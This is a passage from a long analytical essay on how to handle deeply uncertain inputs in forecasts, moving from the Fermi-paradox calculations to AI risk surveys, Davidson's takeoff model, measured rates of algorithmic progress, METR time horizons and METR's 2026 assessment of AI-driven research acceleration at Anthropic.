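The cancellation is complete only if the whole gap comes from past progress and growth continues at its past rate. A gap based on the human brain isn't linked to recent algorithmic progress in this way. The correlation can also be negative. Someone who thinks AI is generally harder than it looks will expect both a large gap and slow growth, which widens the range for the date. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on where the estimates came from, and a forecaster who can't determine it should run the model with both signs.

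### Dissolving the Fermi Paradox

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why humans had seen no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy with so many stars. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the puzzle comes largely from using single numbers where the evidence supports only very wide ranges. Their paper has become a template for handling inputs that are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

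"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with an invented example in which nine factors multiply to give the probability that a star has a civilisation. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives one chance in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 × 10^−44. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

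The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, but the draws are spread around it differently. A few draws with high values in most factors produce huge numbers of civilisations, while half of the draws give an expected number below about nine. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often the galaxy is empty.

The real calculation uses the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way. Sandberg and colleagues collected published estimates of each factor and of N itself. The published estimates of N run from 3 × 10^−4 to 10^8, and 64% of them are above 100, values that would make an empty galaxy almost impossible. The researchers then made new estimates of N by picking one published value for each factor at random and multiplying them. The median was 100 and the mean 53 million, but 30% of the results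 were below 1, which they treat as the probability that humans are alone in the galaxy. In 10% of the draws, N was below 10^−10, low enough for humans to be alone in the observable universe.

For a second calculation, they set the ranges themselves. They gave six of the factors log-uniform distributions, meaning that every tenfold range within the limits is equally likely.

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
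| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per system with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction of those planets that develop life | From a lognormal rate with a median of one origin of life per planet and a standard deviation of 50 OOM |
| Fraction of those that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
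| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The mean of N is now 27 million and the median is 0.32. The probability that humans are alone rises from 30% to 52% for the galaxy and from 10% to 38% for the observable universe.

Finally, they updated these probabilities on the fact that no one has detected another civilisation. The software company Lumina, which rebuilt the model, did this by weighting each draw by the probability of detecting nothing if that draw were true. Unlike discarding runs, this suits evidence that makes a draw less likely without ruling it out. In the original paper, having found nothing around 1,000 nearby stars raises the 52% only to 53%. The absence of any civilisation that has settled the galaxy raises it to 99.6%, assuming that such civilisations would have spread and that we would notice them. The update mostly changes the least certain factor,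 the fraction of planets with life. Its median falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on the evidence, while the median lifetime of a civilisation falls by a factor of two at most.

### Objections to the ranges

The result of the second calculation depends almost entirely on the range for the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues made that range so wide because life may have required the chance assembly of a long molecule. The odds of that fall exponentially with the molecule's length, so moderate uncertainty about the length makes the odds uncertain by hundreds of orders of magnitude. When they set all the other factors to the most optimistic published values, the probability that we are alone in the galaxy was still 41%.

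With a distribution this wide, nearly every habitable planet develops life in about half of the draws, and almost none does in most of the rest. The other ranges leave about a 10% chance that humans are alone in the galaxy if life always develops, and make it nearly certain if life almost never does. The 52% is roughly the average of these two cases, so it depends heavily on the median of one origin per planet, which the researchers say they chose because it made their argument harder to support.

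Lumina considers the range implausibly large. Replacing it with a fixed 16% chance of life gives a 17% probability of being alone in the galaxy, and a distribution that favours low chances without extreme values gives 23%. Lumina's version of the original model gave 48% instead of 52%, a difference Lumina could not explain. The standard deviation of 50 was probably entered in natural logarithms, which makes it about 22 OOM (50 / 2.303). The quartiles that Lumina reports for the rate, 2 × 10^−15 and 4 × 10^14, match this smaller value. Recalculating with 22 gives 48%, and with 50 it gives 52%.

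The chance of an empty galaxy depends less on the extreme range for the fraction of planets with life than the chance of an empty observable universe does. If that fraction had the narrower log-uniform range used for the fraction with intelligence, 0.001 to 1, the probability of being alone in the galaxy would still be about 26%. The probability of being alone in the observable universe would be zero, because the lowest values of all seven factors multiply to 10^−8, which is above the threshold of 10^−10.

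A log-uniform distribution can also look more neutral than it is. It needs a lower limit, since otherwise its total probability would be infinite, and the limit is often arbitrary. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, chose 10^−100 and said the choice was arbitrary. Brian Lacki's *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) proposes spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the exponent instead. Between 10^−1 and 10^−100, a log-uniform distribution puts 9% of its probability above 10^−10, while Lacki's puts half there. Neither choice comes from data, and the same is true of a log-uniform range for the compute that AGI requires.

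### Objections to independence

Picking each published value separately breaks any link between the values that one author chose. A draw can combine one author's very low figure for life with another's very low figure for intelligence, so the low tail of the new estimates spans more than 30 orders of magnitude, even though the lowest published N is 3 × 10^−4. Breaking these links may be an advantage, because published totals tend to cluster into an optimistic group and a pessimistic one, and authors may have chosen their factors to suit a total they already believed. But if they had good reasons for choosing those values together, random draws ignore those reasons.

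Verendel and Häggström show that a model's conclusion can reverse depending on whether its probabilities are assumed to be independent. They asked whether finding primitive life elsewhere would be bad news for humanity. The absence of visible supercivilisations suggests that at least one step on the way to them is very unlikely. If life turned out to be common, the unlikely step would probably come later, perhaps after humanity's present stage. In their calculations, the discovery is bad news if the probabilities of the steps are independent. It is good news if they are perfectly correlated because a universe is either generally favourable or hostile to complexity, though Verendel and Häggström consider perfect correlation too extreme.

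In reply, Sandberg and colleagues report only modest effects from two possible causes of correlation, life spreading between stars and gamma-ray bursts sterilising whole regions. Sandberg's blog post *The Drake equation and correlations* considers more such mechanisms and concludes that the factors are probably close to independent. This answers only part of the objection, because the post is mostly about conditions that vary from place to place, whereas Verendel and Häggström were concerned with what people believe. Two physically separate processes can both depend on a fact nobody knows, such as how readily matter organises itself.

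The independence assumption hardly affects the 52% figure, though. If all seven factors were perfectly correlated, the probability of being alone in the galaxy would fall only to about 48%, because the life factor has a much wider range than the others. Dependence has a larger effect when several inputs have ranges of similar width.

### The same method applied to AI risk

Alex Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applies the random mixing of estimates to the chance that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe. Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation that put the chance at 15%. Although the essay is about risk rather than timing, it tests whether giving each step a range makes the result too low, which is a concern for any model that multiplies many steps.

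Bates asked 42 people for the probability of each of six steps in a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, assuming that someone builds AGI and that the earlier steps have happened. The average answers for the first three steps were 97% that there would be strong incentives to use AGI, 73% that aligned systems would be harder to build than superficially attractive misaligned ones, and 63% that nobody would deliberately give the AGI a catastrophic task. For the last three, they were 85% that the AGI would get the chance to do great damage, 57% that it would go on to disempower humanity, and 87% that this would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the unrounded averages gives an 18.7% probability that all six steps happen. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each using one randomly chosen answer per step. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%, and about half of them were below 3%.

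Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of summary statistic. When draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, apart from random error and any cleaning of the data. Bates accordingly reports a simple average of around 15%. Each of Bates's draws is already a probability, so the overall chance of catastrophe is the average of the draws, whereas in the Fermi calculation each draw of N was a number of civilisations and the question was how often N fell below 1. If two possible worlds are equally likely, with risks of 20% and 0.2%, the overall risk is 10.1%, though the geometric mean is 2%.

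The geometric mean falls below the average because a probability cannot exceed 1. A step at 60% can rise by a factor of at most 1.7 but can fall by a factor of 60, to 1%, and no high answer elsewhere can offset that drop. D and g have no such ceiling, and their ranges are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so widening them does not move the median of T.

Independence causes a different error. Suppose that at each of six steps half of the respondents answer 90% and half answer 30%.

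| How the answers go together | Average risk | Geometric mean | Share of results below 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people give the low answer every time | 27% | 2.0% | 50% |
| The answers are independent | 4.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
| Everyone gives exactly three low answers | 2.0% | 2.0% | 100% |

The geometric mean is the same in every row because the average of the logarithms does not depend on how the answers are correlated. Assuming independence therefore did not produce Bates's 1.6%, but it can make the average risk far too low. If people who doubt one step tend to doubt the others, mixing different people's answers removes most of the cases in which all six steps are likely, and those cases account for nearly all of the average risk. This may partly explain why Bates's respondents gave an average of 23.2% when he asked them directly for the overall risk, compared with 18.7% from the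 separate steps, though inconsistent answers may also contribute to the gap.

Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and thinks the problem is solvable, but not with the statistics he knows. He checked whether the number of steps mattered by merging the six into four, and found that the geometric mean barely changed. However, he appears to have merged steps by multiplying each respondent's answers, which leaves the geometric mean the same whatever the data, so this result could not have revealed a problem. The share of very low results did fall, as one would expect if each respondent's answers were correlated and the six-step model was mixing them with other respondents' answers. A better test would multiply each respondent's own six answers and compare the 42 products with the 5,000 mixed ones.

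The 1.6% is best read as the typical result of mixing the respondents' views. The averages, which give 15% to 23%, are a better starting point for the probability of catastrophe implied by the survey. How far to trust that range depends on whether the respondents are likely to be right.

### Davidson's simulation of AI takeoff

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model has many more inputs than T = D / g, and they affect one another as the simulation runs. Newer data have made its forecast dates outdated, but it is still a good example of how inputs depend on one another in a large model.

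In the model, money and researchers improve chips and algorithms, with diminishing returns and delays such as the time needed to build chip factories. Developers use the growing effective compute for ever larger training runs. When a run passes the requirement for a given share of cognitive tasks, and there is enough compute to run the resulting AI, AI takes over those tasks and the human workers move to the remaining ones. At 6% automation, investors "wake up" and spending grows faster. AI also does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms, so progress speeds up until AI can do every cognitive task that people did in 2022.

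The inputs include the training requirement for full automation, the gap between 20% and full automation, and the compute needed to run the AI. Other inputs set the returns to research and how easily automated work can substitute for human work. Davidson drew sets of input values from distributions that expressed his own beliefs, then ran the model on each set.

The median year for AGI was 2043, with a 10th percentile of 2029 and a 90th percentile beyond 2100. Full automation arrived before 2100 in 89% of the runs. The simulation's average AGI year of 2051 is hard to interpret because runs that pass 2100 without AGI have no date to average.

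The median takeoff, measured from 20% automation to full automation, was 2.9 years. This is shorter than the five years between the median dates for the two milestones, 2038 and 2043. The simulation sorts each result separately, so those two dates need not come from the same run, and takeoff has to be measured within each run before taking the median. The difference between the average dates does equal the average takeoff, which was 5.1 years. The average is higher than the median because a minority of runs took much longer than the rest, with a 90th percentile of 12.5 years.

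Davidson built some of the dependence into the model. It calculates the compute requirement for every level of automation from two inputs, the requirement for full automation and the gap between that and the requirement for 20% automation. With his best guesses of 10^36 FLOP and 4 orders of magnitude (OOM), 20% automation needs 10^32 FLOP and 5% automation needs about 10^30.6. If someone decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute but leaves the estimate for 20% automation alone, the requirement for full automation becomes 10^39 FLOP and the gap becomes 7 OOM. The formula then lowers the requirement for 5% automation to 10^29.5 FLOP, about twelve times less than before, and rapid growth in AI investment begins roughly two and a half years earlier.

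This makes some sense, since tasks that are widely spread out above the 20% level may be widely spread out below it too. But a forecaster could reasonably believe that the spread among the hardest tasks is no evidence about the spread among the easiest. They couldn't express that belief by changing the correlation between the two inputs, because the link is in the formula that turns those inputs into requirements.

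Dependence between inputs also affects the conclusions people draw from the model. Davidson concluded that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI, because a larger gap with the same final requirement lets AI start helping with research sooner. This holds if only the gap changes, but the evidence that persuades someone to expect a slow takeoff may also affect other inputs. For example, if some tasks are especially hard to automate, the automated ones may also be poor substitutes for them. With the training requirement still at 10^36 FLOP, takeoff can be slower and AGI later if the gap rises from 4 to 7 OOM, substitution in research becomes harder, and running a less well-trained AI on more compute is no longer an option.

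## Why the link between compute and capability changes

Davidson's model and the formula T = D / g both count a better method as extra compute. Published estimates of how fast methods improve range from 1.7x to 60x a year, mostly because researchers measured different things. The pace of AI progress also appears to have changed since 2024, so even a good estimate may be out of date.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

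Researchers first fix a level of performance. They work out how much compute the first system to reach it used, then how little a later system needed. If the first used C₀ and a system t years later used C₁, then

yearly factor = (C₀ / C₁)^(1/t)

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019, a newer network could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with 44 times less training compute. This is equivalent to the required compute falling by a factor of 1.7 each year, or halving every 16 months.

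Compute requirements fell faster on other tasks. A translation system with a new design beat its predecessor from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a 3.9x reduction per year. A Go program needed eight times less compute than one from a year earlier.

Developers seldom train a new language model to exactly the same performance as an old one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, therefore fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. They found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold reduction per year (interval: 1.8 to 5.3).

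In December 2025, Epoch AI made a newer estimate for general capability, using a scale that combines many benchmarks. Its central figure was about 6x a year, with a range from 1x (no progress) to 50x. Such estimates are so uncertain partly because the newest models are usually also the largest, which makes the effects of recency and size hard to separate.

The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It estimated that the compute developers need to match a capability level someone else has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

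Catch-up rates depend heavily on which models one compares. On Epoch AI's capability index, Google's PaLM scored 114.6 in April 2022. Microsoft's phi-3-mini scored 117.3 two years later, and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B scored 115.5 in July 2024. Training compute is commonly approximated as six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) of training text. Using the developers' published model and dataset sizes, this gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for PaLM, 7.5 × 10^22 for phi-3-mini and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama 3.1-8B. The compute needed to match PaLM therefore fell by about 5.5x a year if one compares it with phi-3-mini, but only 1.7x a year if one compares it with Llama.

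Both later models are awkward choices for this comparison. Meta trained its model on much more text than was efficient for training, because small models take less compute to run. Microsoft trained phi-3-mini partly on text written by larger models, and the total leaves out the compute used for those models. PaLM's score is also very uncertain, with an interval from 98.9 to 118.8.

| Estimate | What it measured | Factor a year | OOM a year | Halving time |
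|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet at recognising images, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | 0.23 | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to predict text equally well, 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 0.45 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Compute to reach a fixed level of general capability | 6x (1x to 50x) | 0.78 (0 to 1.7) | 4.6 months |
| MIRI | Compute for followers to match a level already reached | 16x to 60x | 1.2 to 1.8 | 2 to 3 months |

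The estimates by Ho and colleagues and by Epoch AI come closest to measuring the same thing. Both concern language models in general, and their ranges overlap, so a forecaster could reasonably pool them after adjusting for the different periods and tests. Hernandez and Brown's figure describes another task in an earlier period. MIRI's range mostly lies inside Epoch AI's, but it applies to followers, who know which methods worked and can train on the output of stronger models.

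Forecasting when someone will first reach a milestone requires the rate at the frontier, which is how quickly better methods improve the results of the largest training runs. Nobody can measure this rate directly for a capability level that no system has reached. If compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year, a gap of 6 OOM takes 6.5 years to close at Hernandez and Brown's rate and 2.4 years at the top of MIRI's range. This comparison uses the same gap for both rates, so it overstates the difference for a forecaster who derived the gap from past progress.

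### Gains that grow with scale

Forecasters who use a single yearly factor assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with an estimate, based on the work of Ho and colleagues, that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without important innovations from those years and found that these innovations accounted for a gain of less than 10x. From the literature, they estimated that the innovations they didn't test multiplied this gain by less than 10, for a total below 100x.

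To find the rest, they compared two language model designs at increasing scales: the LSTM, which was common before 2017, and the transformer, which replaced it. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Extrapolating that growth to large models raised the total to 6,930x, most of it from the switch to transformers. Over 11 years this is about 2.2x a year, compared with at most 1.5x a year for small models.

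Suppose the error L of each design falls as a power of compute, with L = aC^−α for the old design and L = bC^−β for the new one. A new-design run of size C then performs as well as an old-design run whose size is proportional to C^(β/α). The saving from switching designs is

gain = k × C^s, where s = β/α − 1

If the two exponents are equal, s is zero and the gain is always k. If s is 0.4 (an illustrative value), every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 2.5, even if nobody invents anything more.

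Part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may therefore be a by-product of growing compute. Suppose compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year and algorithms by 0.5, for a total of 1.2, as in earlier examples. With s at 0.4, scale accounts for 0.28 of the 0.5 and new methods for the other 0.22. If compute growth fell to 0.4 OOM a year, the scale-dependent part would fall to 0.16 and total growth to 0.78. A model with a fixed rate of algorithmic progress would instead put total growth at 0.9, and would forecast that a gap of 6 OOM closes in 6.7 years rather than 7.7.

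The evidence for this effect comes mostly from one design change. Gundlach and colleagues found that many other innovations depended little on scale, and they extrapolated the 6,930x figure from fairly small experiments. The effect would also be much smaller if a modern model were compared with an early transformer instead of an LSTM. A forecaster who uses a yearly factor should therefore check which model size it applies to and which older method it was measured against.

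### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It also reports that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40%, starting in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

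The size of the acceleration depends on the dates compared. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose by 16.6 points a year between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The rate up to April 2024 was 7.9 points a year starting from GLaM, a Google model of December 2021, but 4.2 starting from GPT-3.5, three months later. Progress therefore became about twice or four times as fast, depending on the starting model. A trend fitted through many models is steadier than a line between two, but the early scores are imprecise, with GPT-3.5's interval running from 104 to 122.

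Training compute did not speed up in the same way. If it grew by about 0.7 OOM a year throughout, and the index's growth rose from roughly 8 to 15 points a year, each OOM of training compute brought about 11 points before the change and 21 after it. An estimate of this conversion factor made in early 2024 would soon have been too low by about a factor of two.

The change has at least two possible explanations. Developers may have found better training methods, which would count as algorithmic progress. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, and training compute doesn't include this. To the extent that the second explanation is right, the forecasting model is missing an input, and a faster rate of algorithmic progress would only approximate its effect. The two explanations lead to different forecasts if developers run short of chips for answering questions before they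 run short of chips for training.

### METR's doubling times and its measuring scale

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI models master most tests so quickly that no single test covers both early and recent models. METR built its time horizon to address this problem by combining three sets of tasks on a single scale of difficulty.

METR has estimated that the time horizon doubles every 207 days over the full record since 2019 (196 days in its January 2026 analysis, *Time Horizon 1.1*), every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. The 207-, 131- and 89-day estimates correspond to growth of 3.4x, 6.9x and 17x a year. METR puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours) would require 3.8 more doublings, which would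 take 2.2 years at the slowest of these three rates and 11 months at the fastest.

Averaging the three figures would be a mistake, because all three include the models released since 2024. The longest record would give the best estimate if growth had been constant. If growth changed in 2024, the longest record mixes two periods, and the shortest describes the current one but with fewer models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR had only six data points for the faster trend when it first suggested a doubling every three to five months. Results for later models supported that suggestion.

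METR also changed the scale. *Time Horizon 1.1* added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes and GPT-4's fell from about 5 minutes to 3.5, although neither model had changed. Because the two horizons changed by different factors, the doubling time calculated from these models alone fell from about 185 days to 150. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is equivalent to about a month of progress at the 89-day doubling time.

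A model's measured time horizon also depends on the required success rate. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The upper limit of the 50% estimate was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from having few long tasks.

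The time-horizon scale now has a ceiling too, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only a lower bound of 16 hours. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* instead estimated the model's horizon by converting its gain on Epoch AI's index into time-horizon doublings. This gave 2.86 doublings in two months, from 12 hours to 87. The estimate assumes that the old relationship between the two measures continues beyond the range where anyone has checked it, and METR's tasks can't be used to distinguish 87 hours from 16. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states in its title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

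Changes of scale probably don't account for the whole acceleration, because Epoch AI's index, which combines many other tests, sped up in the same year. But both measures favour tasks whose results are easy to grade. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on actual work inside OpenAI and Google show much less impressive progress. Between June and October, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

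Naam's data are closer to what an employer cares about, but four months at one company is a short record. Staff may also hand over messier work as AI improves, which would hold down the measured horizon. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail, so his argument is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's progress has accelerated.

### When AI speeds up AI research

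The rate can also change because AI helps to develop its own successors. A simple way to write this is

growth in effective compute = c + a × u

where c is the growth of training compute, a is the growth from algorithms without AI's help, and u is the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress. As AI becomes more capable, u rises, so growth depends on how far development has already come.

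Suppose c is 0.7 OOM a year, a is 0.5 OOM a year, and u starts at 1 and doubles with every 2 OOM of effective compute. A gap of 6 OOM then closes in 2.9 years, compared with 5 years if u stayed at 1. Over those 2.9 years, the growth rate of effective compute rises from 1.2 to 4.7 OOM a year.

Research may also become harder as people use up the easier ideas. If the difficulty of further algorithmic progress also doubled every 2 OOM, the two effects would cancel and the gap would still take 5 years to close. If it doubled every 4 OOM, the gap would close in 3.9 years. Past data provide little evidence about u, because AI contributed almost nothing to research for most of the period they cover.

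### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of such feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined training compute records and internal benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews.

METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to findings quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3x or 3x. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it extends to broader capability.

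METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The wider range of 1.3x to 3x is therefore better for forecasting.

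The ratio also depends on the earlier rate. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Anthropic's true earlier rate was 20, the ratio falls to 1.45. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got a similar ratio, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

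### A jump or a faster trend

METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's earlier published estimate of 1.7x because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, whose training runs finished between July and October.

A single large improvement can look like a faster trend when there are few data points after it. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's graph and finds that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, also fits quite well. This is still a substantial acceleration, but it gives later dates than a trend twice as steep, because the jump would not recur.

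In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested four possible causes of that jump in the spring. Anthropic had been behind on the index and may have just caught up. It may also have used unusually large amounts of compute for one generation, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use and was perhaps five times larger. The third possible cause was that AI was learning general skills for long tasks, which would make the faster progress last. The fourth, which Todd doubted, was that AI had made researchers much more productive.

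METR later had evidence that Todd lacked. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and the unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. This weakens the compute explanation but doesn't rule out a jump from some other source.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises the argument that more staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but don't explain why it lasted. The argument is reasonable, but one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

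Lifland and colleagues read METR's figures as a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. One way to get this is to attribute 80% of a 2x acceleration to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. With the same share, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x becomes 1.2x to 2.4x. Uncertainty about the share would widen this range.

Staff gave far higher estimates in informal Slack polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing. Even if accurate, such figures describe individual productivity, which can rise much faster than the company's progress.

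### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which forecasters would most like to have. METR says it saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

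Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster.

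METR and Anthropic differed more over what the company had told the public in August. Anthropic wrote then that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for early warning.

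The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress meets this definition if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI research by AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has crossed this threshold. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it. The public evidence can't settle whether it has, because the plausible range runs from 1.3x to 3x.

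### From an index to effective compute

METR's estimate cannot be used directly in T = D / g, because it describes points on an index, while g is growth in effective compute. The two match only if each OOM of effective compute always adds the same number of points.

In the running example, g is 1.2 OOM a year, of which 0.7 comes from compute and 0.5 from algorithmic progress. If compute grows no faster, doubling g would require algorithmic progress to rise to 1.7 OOM a year, or from 3.2x to 50x. Even increasing g by a factor of 1.3 would require algorithmic progress of about 7x a year, and tripling g would require about 800x.

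The larger figures are hard to believe for a whole year of frontier research. Either Anthropic's methods improved extraordinarily fast, or each OOM of effective compute now adds more points than it used to. In the second case, progress on the tests would still be faster, but a forecaster who simply doubled g would be attributing a change in the conversion factor to the growth rate, and would also have to re-estimate the gap D.

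## Modelling an input whose value changes over time

Suppose three equally careful teams measured g, the growth of effective compute, in 2022, 2024 and 2026. They found 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4 OOM a year, each with a standard error of 0.2. A forecaster who treats these as readings of one fixed value would average them to 1.07 and estimate that a gap of 6 OOM takes 5.6 years to close. If growth has sped up, that average fits the middle of the period better than 2026. At the rate measured in 2026, the gap would close in 4.3 years.

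Running the pool through an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation adds a second error, because each run draws one value of g and keeps it until the end. With a linear pool, a third of the runs would use a rate near 0.8 for the whole forecast, although that measurement is four years old, so the range can be too wide for the present. The range can also be too narrow for the future, because no run includes another change in g.

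### How the spread grows with time

Progress after t years is the sum of each year's growth. Its uncertainty depends on how the growth rate varies from year to year, and there are three simple assumptions to compare. In each, s is the standard deviation of the forecaster's estimate for a single year's growth.

If g is fixed but unknown, an error in the estimate repeats every year, and the standard deviation of total progress is

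s × t

If growth varies independently from year to year around a known average, good and bad years partly cancel, and the standard deviation is

s × √t

If g starts at an uncertain value and then drifts, the standard deviation is

√(s²t² + q²t³/3)

where q is the standard deviation of the change in g over one year. The t³ arises because changes in the rate accumulate and each one affects every later year. A change u years from now alters progress for the remaining t − u years, and adding up q²(t − u)² over the whole period gives q²t³/3.

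With s at 0.25 and q at 0.2 OOM a year, the standard deviation of total progress in OOM is:

| Years ahead | Fixed but unknown | Independent yearly noise | Drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.79 | 4.4 |

Suppose the best guess for g is 1.2 OOM per year, so that expected progress after ten years is 12 OOM whether the rate is fixed or drifts. The chance that a gap of 6 OOM remains after ten years is about 0.8% if the rate is fixed and 9% if it drifts. Drift also raises the chance of closing the gap within three years, from 0.07% to 0.6%. Holding g constant therefore understates the chances of both very early and very late arrival.

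These figures use normal distributions, which allow g to become negative. After ten years of drift, about 4% of the simulated rates would be below zero, meaning that effective compute is shrinking. Letting the logarithm of g drift instead keeps g positive.

The two terms under the square root are equal when t is 3s²/q², or 4.7 years in this example. After that, future changes in g widen the forecast more than uncertainty about its present value does. A perfect measurement of today's g would lower the ten-year figure only from 4.4 to 3.7 OOM.

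The value of q is a guess, but 0.2 is not unreasonably high. Annual growth in the computing power of AI chips sold fell by about 0.4 OOM between 2023 and 2024, which would be a change of two standard deviations if q were 0.2.

### Recent windows and discounting

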